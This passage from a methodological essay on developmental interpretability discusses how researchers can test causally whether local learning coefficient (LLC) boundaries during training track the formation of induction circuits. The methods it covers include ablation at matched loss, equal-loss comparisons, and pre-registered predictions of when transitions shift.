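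The researchers also retrained 100 networks on each dataset. When the new examples raised the LLC of the nesting algorithm, all 100 networks learned to count instead. Changing the LLC this way is closer to intervening on degeneracy than delaying a circuit is, but the new examples also change the gradients during training.

The same method could test a boundary in a language model. A researcher would recompute the LLC curve on texts without repeated patterns and keep the original loss curve and output trajectory. If the boundary at step 8,500 reflects the induction circuit, it should weaken or disappear on the new LLC curve. The sampler settings have to stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues compared LLC curves on different datasets, they also changed nβ, which may be why one boundary moved. A checkpoint's gradient can also differ between datasets, so the researcher would need to check the gradient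 term.

Another option is to remove a structure while holding the loss fixed. Singh and colleagues' networks would suit this because their induction heads are redundant. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. Because the loss can change slightly without affecting accuracy, a researcher would first train the altered network briefly until its loss matched the original's, and check that this training had not replaced the missing head. Any remaining difference in the LLC estimate could not then come from the level of the loss, although the gradients might still differ.

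Where researchers can't hold the loss fixed, they can compare runs at equal loss instead of equal steps. Suppose a boundary normally falls at step 8,500, where the loss is 3.5, and delaying the circuit moves it to step 12,000. If the loss at step 12,000 is again 3.5, the boundary may follow the loss. If the delayed run passed 3.5 at step 9,500 without a boundary, the level of the loss can't explain when the boundary occurs.

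Holding a rival cause fixed can show whether it explains a delayed transition. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) blended each example's internal representation with 10% of another's, to stop the representations from collapsing into a few directions. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average over ten seeds. Changes in the size of the weights might have contributed, so the paper repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match their size in ordinary training. The average delay grew to 8,304 steps, so the size of the weights does not explain it. The blending also changes the loss that training minimises, and that change could still explain the delay.

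### Predicting the shift first

Researchers can also commit to a prediction before they see the result. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) did so in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a transformer with three million weights. They expected extra training on repeated patterns to have different effects at different times. To predict when it would help, they estimated whether the losses on different repeated patterns rose and fell together as the weights varied. They then counted the tokens in those patterns four times as heavily as usual during a single 500-step window. All the runs used the same starting weights and data order, so neither could explain a difference in timing.

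The results broadly matched the prediction. Extra weight delayed or disrupted the induction circuit in the earliest windows, made little difference to its timing in a window starting at step 2,000, and made it form sooner in windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000. The prediction specified the direction of the effect but not the number of steps. All the runs shared one starting point, so the experiment can't show how much the effect varies between seeds. Lee and colleagues measured attention patterns and loss-based influence, not the LLC.

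The experiments in *Training, learning and inference* (2026) combine sealed predictions with a control. Pausing updates to the weights or the optimiser's memory delayed a capability by 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps in three tests, whereas changing the limit on gradient size did not reproduce those delays. However, stopping all learning should delay every later boundary, so a pause isn't selective.

A numerical prediction is much less likely to succeed by luck than a prediction of direction. If a boundary were equally likely to move earlier or later by chance, three predictions of direction would all succeed one time in eight. If it were equally likely to land anywhere in a 10,000-step range, three predictions accurate to within 500 steps either way would all succeed only one time in a thousand. Making a numerical prediction also prevents researchers from choosing the matching rule after seeing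 the curves. It doesn't rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same shift, such as a change in the loss that moves every detector.

The sixteen models from *Patterning* would be a good place to look for the causal connection that Hoogland and colleagues left to future work. If the boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 mark the growth of the induction circuit, they should come earlier in the models with weights of 2 and 4, and weaken or disappear in those with a weight of 0. The boundary at step 900 should not move. All sixteen models trained to around step 20,000 by repeating about 4,000 steps' worth of data, which could shift boundaries or create new ones. The dates for comparison should therefore come from the four models with a weight of 1, which trained in the same way, rather than from the original run. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also suppresses copying in much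 larger models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, by leaving selected tokens out of the training loss.
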